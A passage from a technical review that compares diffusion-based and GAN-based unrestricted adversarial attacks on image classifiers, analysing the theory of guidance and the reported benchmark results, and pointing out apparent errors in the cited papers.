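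Step counts are a poor guide to running time. AdvDiffuser, AdvDiff and ScoreAdv never backpropagate through the denoiser, while DiffAttack and IDATA do so at every iteration. Dai and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per image for AdvDiff, 28.2 for DiffAttack and 38.6 for AdvDiffuser. DiffAttack took three times as long as AdvDiff with less than a sixth of the steps, though it also ran on a different diffusion model. In the same test, AutoAttack, a standard set of perturbation-based attacks, took half a second, and Song's search with BigGAN as the generator took 11.2 seconds, longer than AdvDiff. Chen, Gao and colleagues also found their diffusion attack faster than Song's on faces, at 12.8 seconds against 23.6. Song's search loses the usual speed advantage of GANs because it runs the generator hundreds of times. An appendix to AdvDiff nevertheless lists slower generation than GANs as a limitation.

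An attacker can also use part of a diffusion system without any denoising. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and adjusts the compressed grid until the decoded picture fools a substitute classifier. A soft penalty limits the change in the pixels. The resulting perturbations are still smooth and consist mostly of coarse structure. Chen, Chen and colleagues credit the denoising process for the smooth perturbations in DiffAttack, but since the decoder can produce similar ones by itself, at least some of that smoothness may come from the autoencoder.

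## Does theory show that diffusion tolerates the attack better?

Dai and colleagues say that their attack, AdvDiff, has theoretical support and that GAN attacks have none. They derive its guidance formula from Bayes' rule and give several reasons why a diffusion model should tolerate an attacker's changes better than a GAN does. The derivation has serious gaps, and a GAN attack can start from a simpler derivation. Some of the other reasons are more convincing, but none is a proof.

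### From Bayes' rule to the guidance term

Suppose the reverse process has reached the noisy image $x_t$. An ordinary denoising step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, where $\mu$ already takes the requested class $y$ into account. The attacker wants to draw $x_{t-1}$ on the condition that the classifier will report the attack class $y_a$. Dai, Liang and Xiao, in *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, start from Bayes' rule:

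$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y_a) = \frac{p(y_a \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)\; p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p(y_a \mid x_t)}.$$

The denominator doesn't depend on $x_{t-1}$, so it only rescales the result. In the numerator, $x_t$ is a noisier copy of $x_{t-1}$ and adds no information about the class, so the class probability simplifies to $p(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$. Dai and colleagues replace this probability with the target classifier's output, $p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$.

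They then approximate its logarithm by a straight line around $\mu$, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. With $v(x) = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ as before,

$$\log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}) \approx \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu) + (x_{t-1} - \mu) \cdot v(\mu).$$

Adding this line to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + (x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot v(\mu) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu - \sigma_t^2\, v(\mu)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

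The right-hand side is again the logarithm of a Gaussian, with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2\, v(\mu)$. The attacker can therefore take the ordinary step and add $\sigma_t^2\, v(\mu)$ to the result. AdvDiff also multiplies this term by the scale $s$ and computes the gradient at the sampled $x_{t-1}$ instead of at $\mu$, because the two should be close. If $\sigma_t^2 = 0.001$, $s = 0.7$ and the gradient for some pixel value is 10, that value moves by 0.007.

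The straight-line approximation is accurate only for small steps. With pixel values from −1 to 1, each step in the DDPM schedule adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 at the start of sampling (step 1,000) and 0.03 by step 50. The usual perturbation limit of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale. Early steps therefore usually change a pixel by more than a successful perturbation attack does, though in random directions that mostly aren't aligned with the classifier's gradient.

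This derivation doesn't cover the DDIM version that AdvDiff uses for ImageNet, because that version has no Gaussian to shift. Dai and colleagues justify it by applying Bayes' rule directly to the gradients. That argument needs no Taylor expansion but still requires the correct gradient for a noisy image.

### A classifier that never saw noise in training

In Bayes' rule, $p(y_a \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the *finished* image will get the label $y_a$, given the half-finished one. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, give the exact gradient, which in the present notation is

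$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y_a \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_f(y_a \mid x_0) \,\big|\, x_t\,\big].$$

The expectation is an average over all the finished images $x_0$ that $x_t$ might become. Suppose a noisy image of a mushroom could turn into any of 100 equally likely pictures, and the classifier would give the attack class a probability of 0.001 for 99 of them and 0.9 for the last. The correct value is about 0.01, and following the correct gradient makes the last picture more likely. AdvDiff instead runs the classifier on the noisy image itself. The classifier was trained only on clean photographs, so there is no reason to expect its output to be near 0.01.

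Averaging also smooths the loss. Shen, Jiang and colleagues prove that if a loss never exceeds $C$, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a slope of at most about $0.8\,C/\sigma$. The loss on a single image has no such limit. In a test without a diffusion model, they started from random backgrounds and followed classifiers' gradients for 1,000 steps. A classifier trained on noisy images produced something that resembled the target, a cock or a goldfinch, while an ordinary ResNet-50 produced unrecognisable patterns. Training on noise may not be enough, however. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) points out that ordinary training rewards correct outputs but leaves the gradients unconstrained, even for classifiers trained on noisy images.

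When Shen, Jiang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards "indigo bird", the classifier's loss could fall low even when the guidance had failed. This is a defect for anyone who wants a picture of the bird, but it may help an attacker, who wants a picture that the classifier confidently puts in the attack class and people don't. More accurate gradients would make the image look more like the attack class, so correcting this flaw in AdvDiff could produce more flipped-label images. The separate noise-trained classifier that Dai and colleagues suggest for the early steps carries the same risk.

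The gradient can also damage image quality. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2024) considers data that lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and an objective whose gradient points straight out of it. The paper proves that adding this gradient at the noisy sample, as AdvDiff does, leaves the finished samples displaced from the subspace. It proposes evaluating the objective on an estimate of the finished image and backpropagating through the denoiser, and proves that this guidance stays within the subspace however the data are distributed there. AdvDiff doesn't backpropagate through the denoiser, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Real images don't lie in a flat subspace, and a classifier's gradient needn't point straight out of the region they occupy, so the result shows one way AdvDiff could fail but not how often it will.

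### The formula for the starting noise

AdvDiff's update to the starting noise $x_T$ has a weaker basis. Dai and colleagues write

$$p(x_T \mid y_a) = \frac{p(y_a \mid x_T, x_0)\; p(x_T \mid x_0)}{p(y_a \mid x_0)}.$$

They then replace $p(y_a \mid x_T, x_0)$ with $p_f(y_a \mid x_T)$, expand its logarithm around $x_0$, and obtain a shift proportional to $v(x_0)$. The two sides aren't equal in general, because only the right-hand side depends on a particular finished image $x_0$.

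The replacement also drops the wrong image. In the denoising step, $x_t$ could be dropped because $x_{t-1}$ is cleaner, but here the cleaner image is $x_0$, the finished image. Once $x_0$ is known, noise added to it afterwards carries no further information about its class, so $p(y_a \mid x_T, x_0) = p(y_a \mid x_0)$. The two probabilities cancel, and Bayes' rule gives no shift.

Even without that error, the expansion would be hard to defend. $x_T$ is almost pure noise and typically differs from $x_0$ by 1 or more in each pixel value, while a well-chosen change of 0.06 can alter a classifier's answer. A linear approximation at $x_0$ can't be relied on to predict the classifier's behaviour that far away. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't justify the update, though it may still work in practice.

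### Does guidance sample what it should?

If the attacker had a perfect classifier for noisy images and used a guidance scale of exactly 1, Bayes' rule would give the right gradient at every noise level, and an accurate sampler would draw from the intended distribution. But AdvDiff uses a scale of $s = 0.7$ for the attack class on ImageNet, and its classifier-free guidance gives the requested class too much weight. Guidance with a scale of $\gamma$ is meant to sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^\gamma$, where $c$ is the class or prompt that guides the sampler.

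Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the intended distribution. The sampler needs the gradient of the distribution obtained by applying the power before adding noise, but guidance applies the power after adding noise, which gives a different result. In their simplest example, two classes occupy separate regions, so $p(c \mid x)$ is 1 throughout one region and 0 throughout the other. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the intended distribution is the same at every scale above 1. Yet strong guidance pushes the samples to the edge of their region furthest from the other class.

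The sampler also affects the distribution that guidance produces. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solve a case where the data are Gaussian with variance 2 and conditioning reduces the variance to 1. At a guidance scale of 3, the intended variance is 0.5, but an exact DDPM sampler gives 0.39 and an exact DDIM sampler gives 0.25. Without guidance, both give 1. AdvDiff uses DDPM for digits and DDIM for ImageNet, so the same guidance formula can produce different distributions in the two experiments.

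Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between denoising towards the condition and taking a step of Langevin dynamics on a sharpened version of the current noisy distribution. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that drifts towards higher probability. Guidance is therefore a recognisable sampling method, although it doesn't produce the distribution given in the usual justification.

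Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, calculate the effect of guidance exactly for a model in which the images of a class form several Gaussian clusters and the unconditional images form one. Guidance at scale $\gamma$ moves each cluster to $\gamma$ times its original distance from the overall average. It also makes the sampler more likely to produce images near the one it would produce from all-zero starting noise. They checked the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts that gave an even split between two kinds of picture, such as a subject facing left or right. As the guidance scale rose, the kind that matched the zero-noise image became more common, but the other kind didn't disappear. AdvDiff's derivation takes the ordinary guided step as its starting distribution, so this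 distortion is present before the attack adds anything.

How much these results matter for large images is disputed. Chidambaram and colleagues prove their theorems for one-dimensional data and large guidance scales. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) find that the error fades as the number of dimensions grows. In their simulations of two Gaussian clusters, strong guidance overshot the target cluster in 2 dimensions but hardly at all in 200. In high dimensions, the sample settles into a cluster early. After that, the predictions with and without the class label agree, so guidance, which amplifies their difference, has no further effect.

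That explanation doesn't extend to adversarial guidance. The classifier-free term vanishes because the label adds nothing once the image has clearly settled on a class. The target classifier's gradient towards a *wrong* class needn't vanish then, and AdvDiff relies on that gradient being useful late in sampling. The theory does give AdvDiff some support, because a late push is less likely to change the class of an image that has already settled on the requested one. In the two-cluster formula, the classifier-free term also returns if something pushes the sample towards the wrong cluster, and it then pulls the sample back.

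A better formula may not solve the problem in general. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some cases every algorithm for sampling a diffusion model's output under a condition takes more than polynomial time, even though sampling without the condition is fast. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The result concerns worst cases, so conditional sampling can still be easy for a particular classifier and set of images.

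### The same rule works for a GAN

Bayes' rule also gives a target for attacks on a GAN's latent vector:

$$q(z) \propto p(z)\; p_f\big(y_a \mid g(z,y)\big).$$

*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result that covers this case. If an attacker draws $z$ from $q$ and runs the generator, each image $x$ appears with a probability proportional to its ordinary probability times $p_f(y_a \mid x)$. This holds because the weight depends only on the image, so all latent vectors that produce the same image get the same weight. The generator doesn't have to be invertible or even smooth.

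Dai and colleagues' objective, $p(x \mid y)$ restricted to images the classifier gets wrong, has a direct counterpart for a GAN. This counterpart needs no Taylor expansion, and the classifier receives only finished images, so their objection that theory can't support an adversarial latent vector fails.

Sampling from $q$ is harder than writing it down. The simplest exact method is to generate ordinary images and keep each one with probability $p_f(y_a \mid x)$. If that probability averages 0.001, the attacker needs about 1,000 images for each one kept. Langevin dynamics uses the gradient instead:

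$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-z + \nabla_z \log p_f\big(y_a \mid g(z,y)\big)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\; n,$$

with a small step size $\eta$ and fresh Gaussian noise $n$. The term $-z$ comes from $p(z)$ and pulls the vector back towards ordinary lengths, which addresses the worry about unfamiliar latent vectors. Song's GAN attack already follows the classifier gradient in this formula. But it replaces $-z$ with a penalty for leaving the neighbourhood of a random starting point and adds no noise, so it searches for one vector that works instead of sampling from $q$.

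Venkatraman and colleagues cite work from 2020 that used such random walks in GAN latent spaces to favour images the discriminator found realistic. The walks can take a long time to move between separate groups of good latent vectors. Venkatraman and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train a small diffusion model that outputs suitable latent vectors directly. They applied this method to tasks such as conditional image generation and protein structures, but its value for attacking classifiers is untested.

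A deterministic diffusion sampler fits the same scheme. If $F(x_T)$ is the finished image that DDIM produces from the starting noise $x_T$, the correct target for that noise is proportional to $p(x_T)\,p_f(y_a \mid F(x_T))$. Following its gradient requires backpropagation through the whole sampler, which AdvDiff's shortcut avoids.

An exact sampler wouldn't guarantee the right label for either kind of generator. Suppose that one image in 1,000 requested as $y$ really shows $y_a$, and that the classifier's probability for $y_a$ is 0.9 on these images and averages 0.001 on genuine images of $y$. In an exact sampler's output, the images of $y_a$ would have a relative weight of $0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$ and the genuine images of $y$ a weight of $0.999 \times 0.001 \approx 0.001$, so nearly half the output would show the wrong class. Exact sampling preserves the requested class only if the generator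 almost never draws the attack class by mistake, and the highest tolerable error rate falls as the classifier improves.

### Many small changes in a large space

Dai and colleagues argue that AdvDiff avoids one strong change to a latent vector by making many small ones during sampling, but small changes can add up. If adversarial guidance is active for the last 200 steps of the DDPM schedule and a pixel's gradient stays the same, the total push on that pixel is about 100 times the largest single push, before any denoising. Song's GAN attack also takes hundreds of small steps. Between steps, the diffusion model denoises the altered image, while the GAN generates a new image from the altered latent vector. The number of steps therefore matters mainly because it determines how often the diffusion model can denoise the altered image.

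The larger search space is a stronger argument for diffusion. With a GAN that has 128 latent numbers, the attacker must find an image that fools the classifier within a 128-dimensional family. A diffusion attack that works on pixels can change every value separately, so it can keep a mushroom's shape and add a faint pattern that fools the classifier, as perturbation attacks do. But this freedom comes from access to the pixels, not from diffusion, and Song's optional pixel noise gives a GAN attack some of it. Changing pixels this way also makes the result more like a perturbation-based adversarial image.

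The argument is weaker for latent diffusion, but it still has some force. In Stable Diffusion, a 512-by-512-pixel image has 786,432 values, while its compressed grid has 16,384, which is 48 times fewer but still far more than a GAN's latent vector has. AdvDiff's guidance altered a compressed grid of this kind in the ImageNet experiments. The decoder converts the grid into an image after the last denoising step, so no denoising step can correct the decoder's mistakes.

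### What denoising repairs, and what it erases

For Gaussian data, one can calculate how much of an attacker's change survives. Let $\tau$ be the spread of the real data in the direction of the change. With an exact denoiser and a deterministic sampler, a change made at step $t$ reaches the finished image multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t\,\tau^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}}.$$

In a direction where real images vary a lot, with $\tau = 0.5$, about 70% of a change made at step 200 survives. In a direction where they hardly vary, with $\tau = 0.01$, less than 2% does. The first direction might be a mushroom's colour, and the second a pattern of pixel-sized specks. The denoiser therefore keeps plausible changes and removes implausible ones, and a GAN generator has no comparable stage. If the diffusion model has learned that images of $y$ never vary in the direction of $y_a$, it should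 remove changes in that direction too.

Adversarial perturbations often look like specks, which denoising can remove. Dai and colleagues write that denoising removes the gradients injected by earlier PGD-based attacks, so those attacks need larger steps and produce worse images. In their tests, DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then denoises it, cut the success rate of AutoAttack's perturbations against a ResNet-50 from 95.1% to 22.2%.

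They suggest that AdvDiff avoids this problem because its guidance follows from Bayes' rule. But the denoiser receives only the altered image, however the change was derived. AdvDiff's gradient comes from the same kind of classifier as a PGD gradient and should be just as easy to remove if it points in the same direction. AdvDiff's advantages more likely come from the size and timing of its changes.

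At step 50, the formula gives a survival rate of about 6% for the specks and 96% for the plausible change. Late guidance is thus more likely to survive, but the denoiser has less opportunity to repair any damage. The best balance between repair and attack success depends on the classifier and the diffusion model, and theory doesn't determine it.

### How steep is a diffusion sampler?

The Lipschitz theorem applies to any fixed map from Gaussian noise to images, including a DDIM sampler taken as a whole. In the earlier example of two clusters at −1 and +1, the sampler must therefore reach the same steepness of 745 as a GAN generator. It can do so more easily because the steepness of successive steps multiplies. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by only two-thirds of a per cent, the whole sampler can stretch them by a factor of more than 700.

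Salmona and colleagues found evidence of this in their experiments on pairs of clusters. The diffusion model kept the clusters apart even though its network stayed much less steep than a GAN generator. They think the whole sampling process is probably much steeper than the network, since it applies the network many times. They also suggest that the noise added at each step may help. However, in their tests on images of 3s and 7s, the diffusion model didn't reproduce the right proportions of the two digits.

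This helps a diffusion model fit the data, but it doesn't make the starting noise safe to alter. In one dimension, an exact DDIM sampler keeps the outputs in the same order as the starting values, so it is the same rank-matching map as the least steep GAN generator. A small shift in the starting noise can still move the output from one cluster to the other. AdvDiff's update to $x_T$ is fully subject to this sensitivity, as are inversion attacks that start from a very noisy grid.

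A change made later passes through only the remaining steps. In the same example, the steepness at the midpoint between the clusters is 745 for a change made at the start, about 510 for one made at step 200 and about 11 for one made at step 50. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the sensitivity by making the change late. In high-dimensional images the choice between clusters may come much earlier, as Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues argue, which would make late changes even safer.

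Some GANs allow late changes similar to those in diffusion models. Poursaeed's attack on StyleGAN, for example, could alter only the inputs to the later layers. A GAN that takes all its input at the first layer doesn't allow this, so part of diffusion's apparent advantage depends on which GAN it is compared with.

### Which arguments are proofs?

The proofs don't show that diffusion tolerates attacks better. The proved results are that guidance can miss its intended distribution, that the steepness bound covers deterministic diffusion samplers, and that the Bayesian target for GAN latent vectors is exact. AdvDiff's denoising update applies a clean-image classifier to noisy images, so it is an approximation, with no bound on its error. Its starting-noise update is a heuristic.

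The best argument for diffusion relies on three plausible mechanisms: the denoiser removes implausible changes, the space is large enough to allow changes that leave the content alone, and the attacker can intervene after the image's class is established. Each could make an attack disrupt the image less, but experiments would have to vary one at a time to show how much each contributes.

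## Do measured results favour diffusion over GANs?

Attack papers usually justify the switch from GANs by citing a comparison that did not test adversarial attacks. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) compared an improved diffusion model with the best GANs of the time on ordinary image generation, using ImageNet and three LSUN collections (bedrooms, horses and cats).

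| Images | GAN | GAN FID | Diffusion FID | GAN recall | Diffusion recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN bedrooms | StyleGAN | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| LSUN horses | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 | 2.57 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| LSUN cats | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 5.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 | 2.97 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
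| ImageNet, 512 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 7.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The ImageNet scores for diffusion depend on classifier guidance. Without it, the diffusion model roughly matched BigGAN-deep at 128 pixels (FID 5.91) but scored clearly worse at 256 pixels (10.94) and 512 pixels (23.24). BigGAN-deep had higher precision than even the guided model at all three sizes, for example 0.87 against 0.82 at 256 pixels. Dhariwal and Nichol thought the two models' pictures looked about equally good, but the diffusion model covered more kinds of picture, such as close-ups of ostrich heads and a tench with nobody holding it.

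In 2021, diffusion models' advantage over GANs was greater in coverage than in the quality of individual images. Wider coverage gives an attacker more images to choose from, but producing a convincing image of the requested class matters more, and the two kinds of model were close on that.

Dhariwal and Nichol also accidentally produced something like an adversarial effect. They used a classifier's gradient, at a scale of 1, to guide a diffusion model that receives no class label. The classifier gave the resulting images about a 50% probability of being corgis, the intended class, but they didn't look like corgis. Increasing the scale to 10 produced convincing ones. The weaker guidance had raised the classifier's confidence without changing the images to match, which is roughly what AdvDiff's adversarial guidance is meant to do.

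FID may understate how good diffusion images look. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues compared 17 metrics with human judgments in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) and found that FID doesn't reflect the realism people see in diffusion images. They recommend replacing the Inception network's features with those of DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. The attack papers still report FID with Inception features.

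### Faces: two different success rates

Chen, Gao and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with Song's GAN attack on CelebA faces made from scratch. Both attacks targeted the gender classifier that Song's team had defended by adversarial training. The classifier labels 97.3% of ordinary faces correctly, and 76.5% under a 50-step PGD attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. AdvDiffuser had a success rate of 99.1% and an FID of 8.4, while the GAN attack had a success rate of 91.1% and an FID of 15.6.

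The two success rates probably measure different things. Chen, Gao and colleagues define success by the classifier's answer alone. Their 91.1% for the GAN attack is exactly the figure that Song and colleagues published for faces, but Song and colleagues were measuring how often crowd workers saw the requested gender in images that had already fooled the classifier. If Chen, Gao and colleagues took the GAN figure from the older paper, the eight-point gap doesn't show which attack fools the classifier more often.

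The FID gap is also hard to interpret, because the comparison gives no FID for either generator without an attack. The AC-GAN may have produced worse faces to begin with. Some of its published faces are incoherent.

### ImageNet: the fullest comparison

Dai and colleagues ran Song's latent search on two stronger GANs, SAGAN (which has self-attention layers) and BigGAN, because the AC-GAN performs poorly on ImageNet. They compared these attacks, which they call U-SAGAN and U-BigGAN, with AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack, using a ResNet-50 as the target. They measured how much quality each diffusion attack lost relative to the same latent diffusion model. DiffAttack edits existing images, so they gave it images generated by that model.

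In the table, "after DiffPure" is the success rate after the DiffPure defence adds noise to the image and removes it. "Adversarially trained" is the success rate against a ResNet-50 trained on PGD images. Arrows point from the generator's score without an attack to its score with one.

| Attack | Success (%) | After DiffPure (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | FID | Inception Score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
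| U-SAGAN | 99.3 | 30.5 | 80.6 | 41.9 → 52.8 | 26.7 → 12.5 | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| U-BigGAN | 96.8 | 40.1 | 81.5 | 19.3 → 25.4 | 250.3 → 129.4 | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4 | 28.9 | 90.6 | 12.3 → 26.8 | 385.5 → 206.8 | 0.94 → 0.70 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8 | 30.6 | 88.4 | 12.3 → 20.5 | 385.5 → 264.3 | 0.94 → 0.83 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8 | 41.6 | 92.4 | 12.3 → 16.2 | 385.5 → 343.8 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 75.2 | 94.5 | 12.3 → 22.8 | 385.5 → 220.8 | 0.94 → 0.85 |

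Success rates against the undefended ResNet-50 don't show a clear advantage for either GANs or diffusion models. Every rate is above 92%, and both GAN attacks beat AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack. The rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed, since AdvDiff counts an image as a success if any of its five runs works. AdvDiff was still faster than U-BigGAN, so its higher success rate doesn't come from taking longer.

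AdvDiff has the best FID by a wide margin, but attacking raised FID by just under a third for both AdvDiff and U-BigGAN. Their FIDs were 7.0 points apart before the attack and 9.2 points apart after it, so about three quarters of AdvDiff's lead over U-BigGAN comes from the original gap between the generators. On sFID, a variant of FID whose features preserve spatial information, AdvDiff's score worsened slightly more than U-BigGAN's (20% against 14%) but remained much better.

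The other diffusion attacks did worse. AdvDiffuser more than doubled its generator's FID to 26.8, slightly worse than U-BigGAN's 25.4. FID ranges from 16.2 to 26.8 for the three original diffusion attacks on one generator, and from 25.4 to 52.8 for Song's attack on two GANs. The attack method and the particular generator therefore matter about as much as the choice between GANs and diffusion. Dai and colleagues reimplemented AdvDiffuser, though, and their version may not perform as well as the attack can.

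### Why the Inception Score exaggerates the difference

The Inception Score fell by 48% for the GAN-based U-BigGAN and by about a tenth for the diffusion-based AdvDiff. However, an adversarial image that also confuses the Inception network lowers the score, even if people find nothing wrong with the picture. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this transferability strongly affects the score.

In their own transfer results, U-BigGAN's images fooled an Inception network 35.3% of the time and AdvDiff's only 14.9%. Untargeted AdvDiff fooled it 42.7% of the time, and its score fell almost as far as U-BigGAN's. So part of an attack's drop in score comes from transferring well. Transfer can't explain the whole drop, because AdvDiffuser's score fell by 46% although its images fooled Inception only 20% of the time.

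Dai and colleagues interpret a fall in precision as a sign of poor images and a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels. BigGAN's results fit this interpretation, since the attack lowered its precision and raised its recall from 0.21 to 0.35, but the attack raised SAGAN's precision. Both measures are also calculated without using the images' classes, so they don't directly show whether labels flipped.

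Truncation could produce the same pattern in BigGAN. It keeps latent vectors near the centre, which gives high precision and very low recall. An attack that pushes the vectors outwards would therefore lower precision and raise recall, even if it flipped no labels. Dhariwal and Nichol's untruncated BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, both between BigGAN's values before and after the attack.

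Other measures compare each attacked image with a reference image. On LPIPS, where lower means more similar, AdvDiff scores 0.03 and the GAN attack U-BigGAN scores 0.50. On SSIM, where higher means more similar, they score 0.96 and 0.32. Evidently AdvDiff made small changes, while U-BigGAN redrew much of the picture. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault, because an unrestricted image doesn't have to resemble any other image. It's also unclear what the images were compared with, because AutoAttack has the worst similarity of all, with an SSIM of 0.21, even though it can change each pixel by at most 8/255. *ScoreAdv* reports an SSIM of 0.65 for PGD, another attack that limits pixel changes.

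Two further measures score each image on its own. U-BigGAN scores 19.4 on BRISQUE (lower is better) and 80.3 on TRES (higher is better), compared with 18.1 and 82.1 for AdvDiff. U-BigGAN also beats DiffAttack on both. Individually, then, the GAN attack's images looked nearly as clean as AdvDiff's. Dai and colleagues see this as further evidence of flipped labels, because a clean image of the wrong thing would also score well.

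### Transfer to other classifiers

In the main comparison's transfer results, U-BigGAN's images made against the ResNet-50 fooled three of the four other networks more often than targeted AdvDiff's did.

| Network tested | U-BigGAN (%) | AdvDiff (%) | AdvDiff, untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30.8 | 20.5 | 52.0 |
| Inception v3 | 35.3 | 14.9 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B | 30.1 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
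| BEiT | 69.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |

An appendix extends the list to twelve networks, and U-BigGAN beats targeted AdvDiff on eight of them. Some of those figures look wrong. U-BigGAN's rates for three networks (18.4%, 22.1% and 16.8%) appear again in the same order for three others, which suggests a copying error. DiffAttack's rate against BEiT is 78.0% in the main paper but 38.6% in the appendix.

Flipped-label images could account for some of the GAN's lead. If a picture requested as a mushroom shows a cabbage, every accurate classifier will disagree with the request, and the picture will seem to transfer perfectly. Such pictures should also count as successes against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels in an image, but U-BigGAN succeeded only 13.1% of the time against it. If that figure is right, not many more than 13% of its ImageNet images can clearly show another class.

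Untargeted AdvDiff fooled all twelve networks more often than U-BigGAN did, and it fooled classifiers other than the one attacked much more often. This comparison is fairer than the one with targeted AdvDiff, because Dai and colleagues describe the GAN attack with an untargeted loss. AdvDiff's untargeted images were only slightly better than U-BigGAN's by FID (22.8 against 25.4) and precision (0.85 against 0.81). The untargeted attack raised its generator's FID by 85%, which removed most of diffusion's advantage in quality.

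### DiffPure and adversarial training as tests

An attack that fools an ordinary classifier may depend on faint patterns that a defence would remove, so Dai and colleagues also tested the images against defences. The evidence for diffusion is better in these tests. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the diffusion attacks succeeded 88% to 95% of the time and the GAN attacks about 81%. Against PGD-trained digit classifiers, AdvDiff reached 88.6% on LeNet and 86.5% on a ResNet-18, while Song's GAN attack reached 79.4% and 75.1%. These gaps of 9 to 11 points may understate diffusion's lead on digits, since participants in a small user study marked far more of the GAN's digits as flipped.

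The ranking is different under DiffPure, where U-BigGAN kept a success rate of 40.1%, almost the same as AdvDiff's 41.6% and about ten points above AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack. The GAN attack changes the content of an image and doesn't rely on faint noise, so it isn't surprising that many of its images still succeed after the noise is removed. Untargeted AdvDiff did far better than any of them, at 75.2%.

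Across eight defences, Dai and colleagues give averages of 36.8% for AdvDiff, 36.2% for DiffAttack and 32.0% for AdvDiffuser. They give no average for U-BigGAN, but its eight results average 33.9%, between AdvDiffuser and the other two diffusion attacks. Untargeted AdvDiff averages 68.9%.

All these rates lack a baseline. A defended classifier also misclassifies some ordinary images, but the tables have no row for unattacked BigGAN or diffusion images. The error rate on those images could be considerable. Pan and colleagues include such a row for photographs, and their eleven undefended classifiers get between 3.0% and 23.5% of them wrong. Without a baseline for generated images, a gap of one or two points between attacks means little.

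### A table of success rates that lists accuracy

Chen, Gao and colleagues also tested AdvDiffuser on CIFAR-10, starting from existing photographs. The caption labels their results as attack success rates, but the figures are almost certainly classifier accuracy after the attack. If they were success rates, AdvDiffuser would fool an undefended classifier only 0.27% of the time, yet the paper reports success close to 100%.

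The difference changes which attack looks stronger. For three strongly defended classifiers, the entries are 9.8% to 11.8% for AdvDiffuser and 80% to 83% for GA-PGD, an attack from the winning entry in a 2021 competition. (GA stands for "geometry-aware"; the attack doesn't use a GAN.) As remaining accuracy, these numbers mean that AdvDiffuser defeated the classifiers about nine times in ten and GA-PGD less than a fifth of the time. A reader who trusted the caption would instead think GA-PGD was seven or eight times as successful as AdvDiffuser.

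On ImageNet, the column is correctly labelled as accuracy. AdvDiffuser reduced three defended classifiers to 0.2% to 0.6% accuracy, compared with 1.0% to 5.6% for GA-PGD, and its FID was about half that of GA-PGD. These results are not evidence about GANs, because they concern edited photographs and include no GAN attack. Pan and colleagues' main table has the opposite labelling error, since its caption describes the entries as accuracy when they are error rates.

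### Retraining on the generated images

Retraining a classifier on an attack's images tests whether it can learn to classify them correctly. Chen, Gao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser's images, one on edited photographs and another on images made from scratch. They then used other methods to attack these classifiers and, for comparison, one that Engstrom and colleagues had trained on perturbations with a small $L_2$ norm. The table gives each classifier's accuracy under these attacks.

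| Test | Trained on edits (%) | Trained on images from scratch (%) | Trained on $L_2$ perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 81.8 | 61.2 | 90.2 |
| $L_\infty$ perturbation, 8/255 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 33.4 |
| $L_2$ perturbation, length 1 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| JPEG distortion | 3.0 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Recolouring | 39.0 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Perceptual attack (bounded by LPIPS) | 35.6 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
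| Spatial warping | 1.5 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

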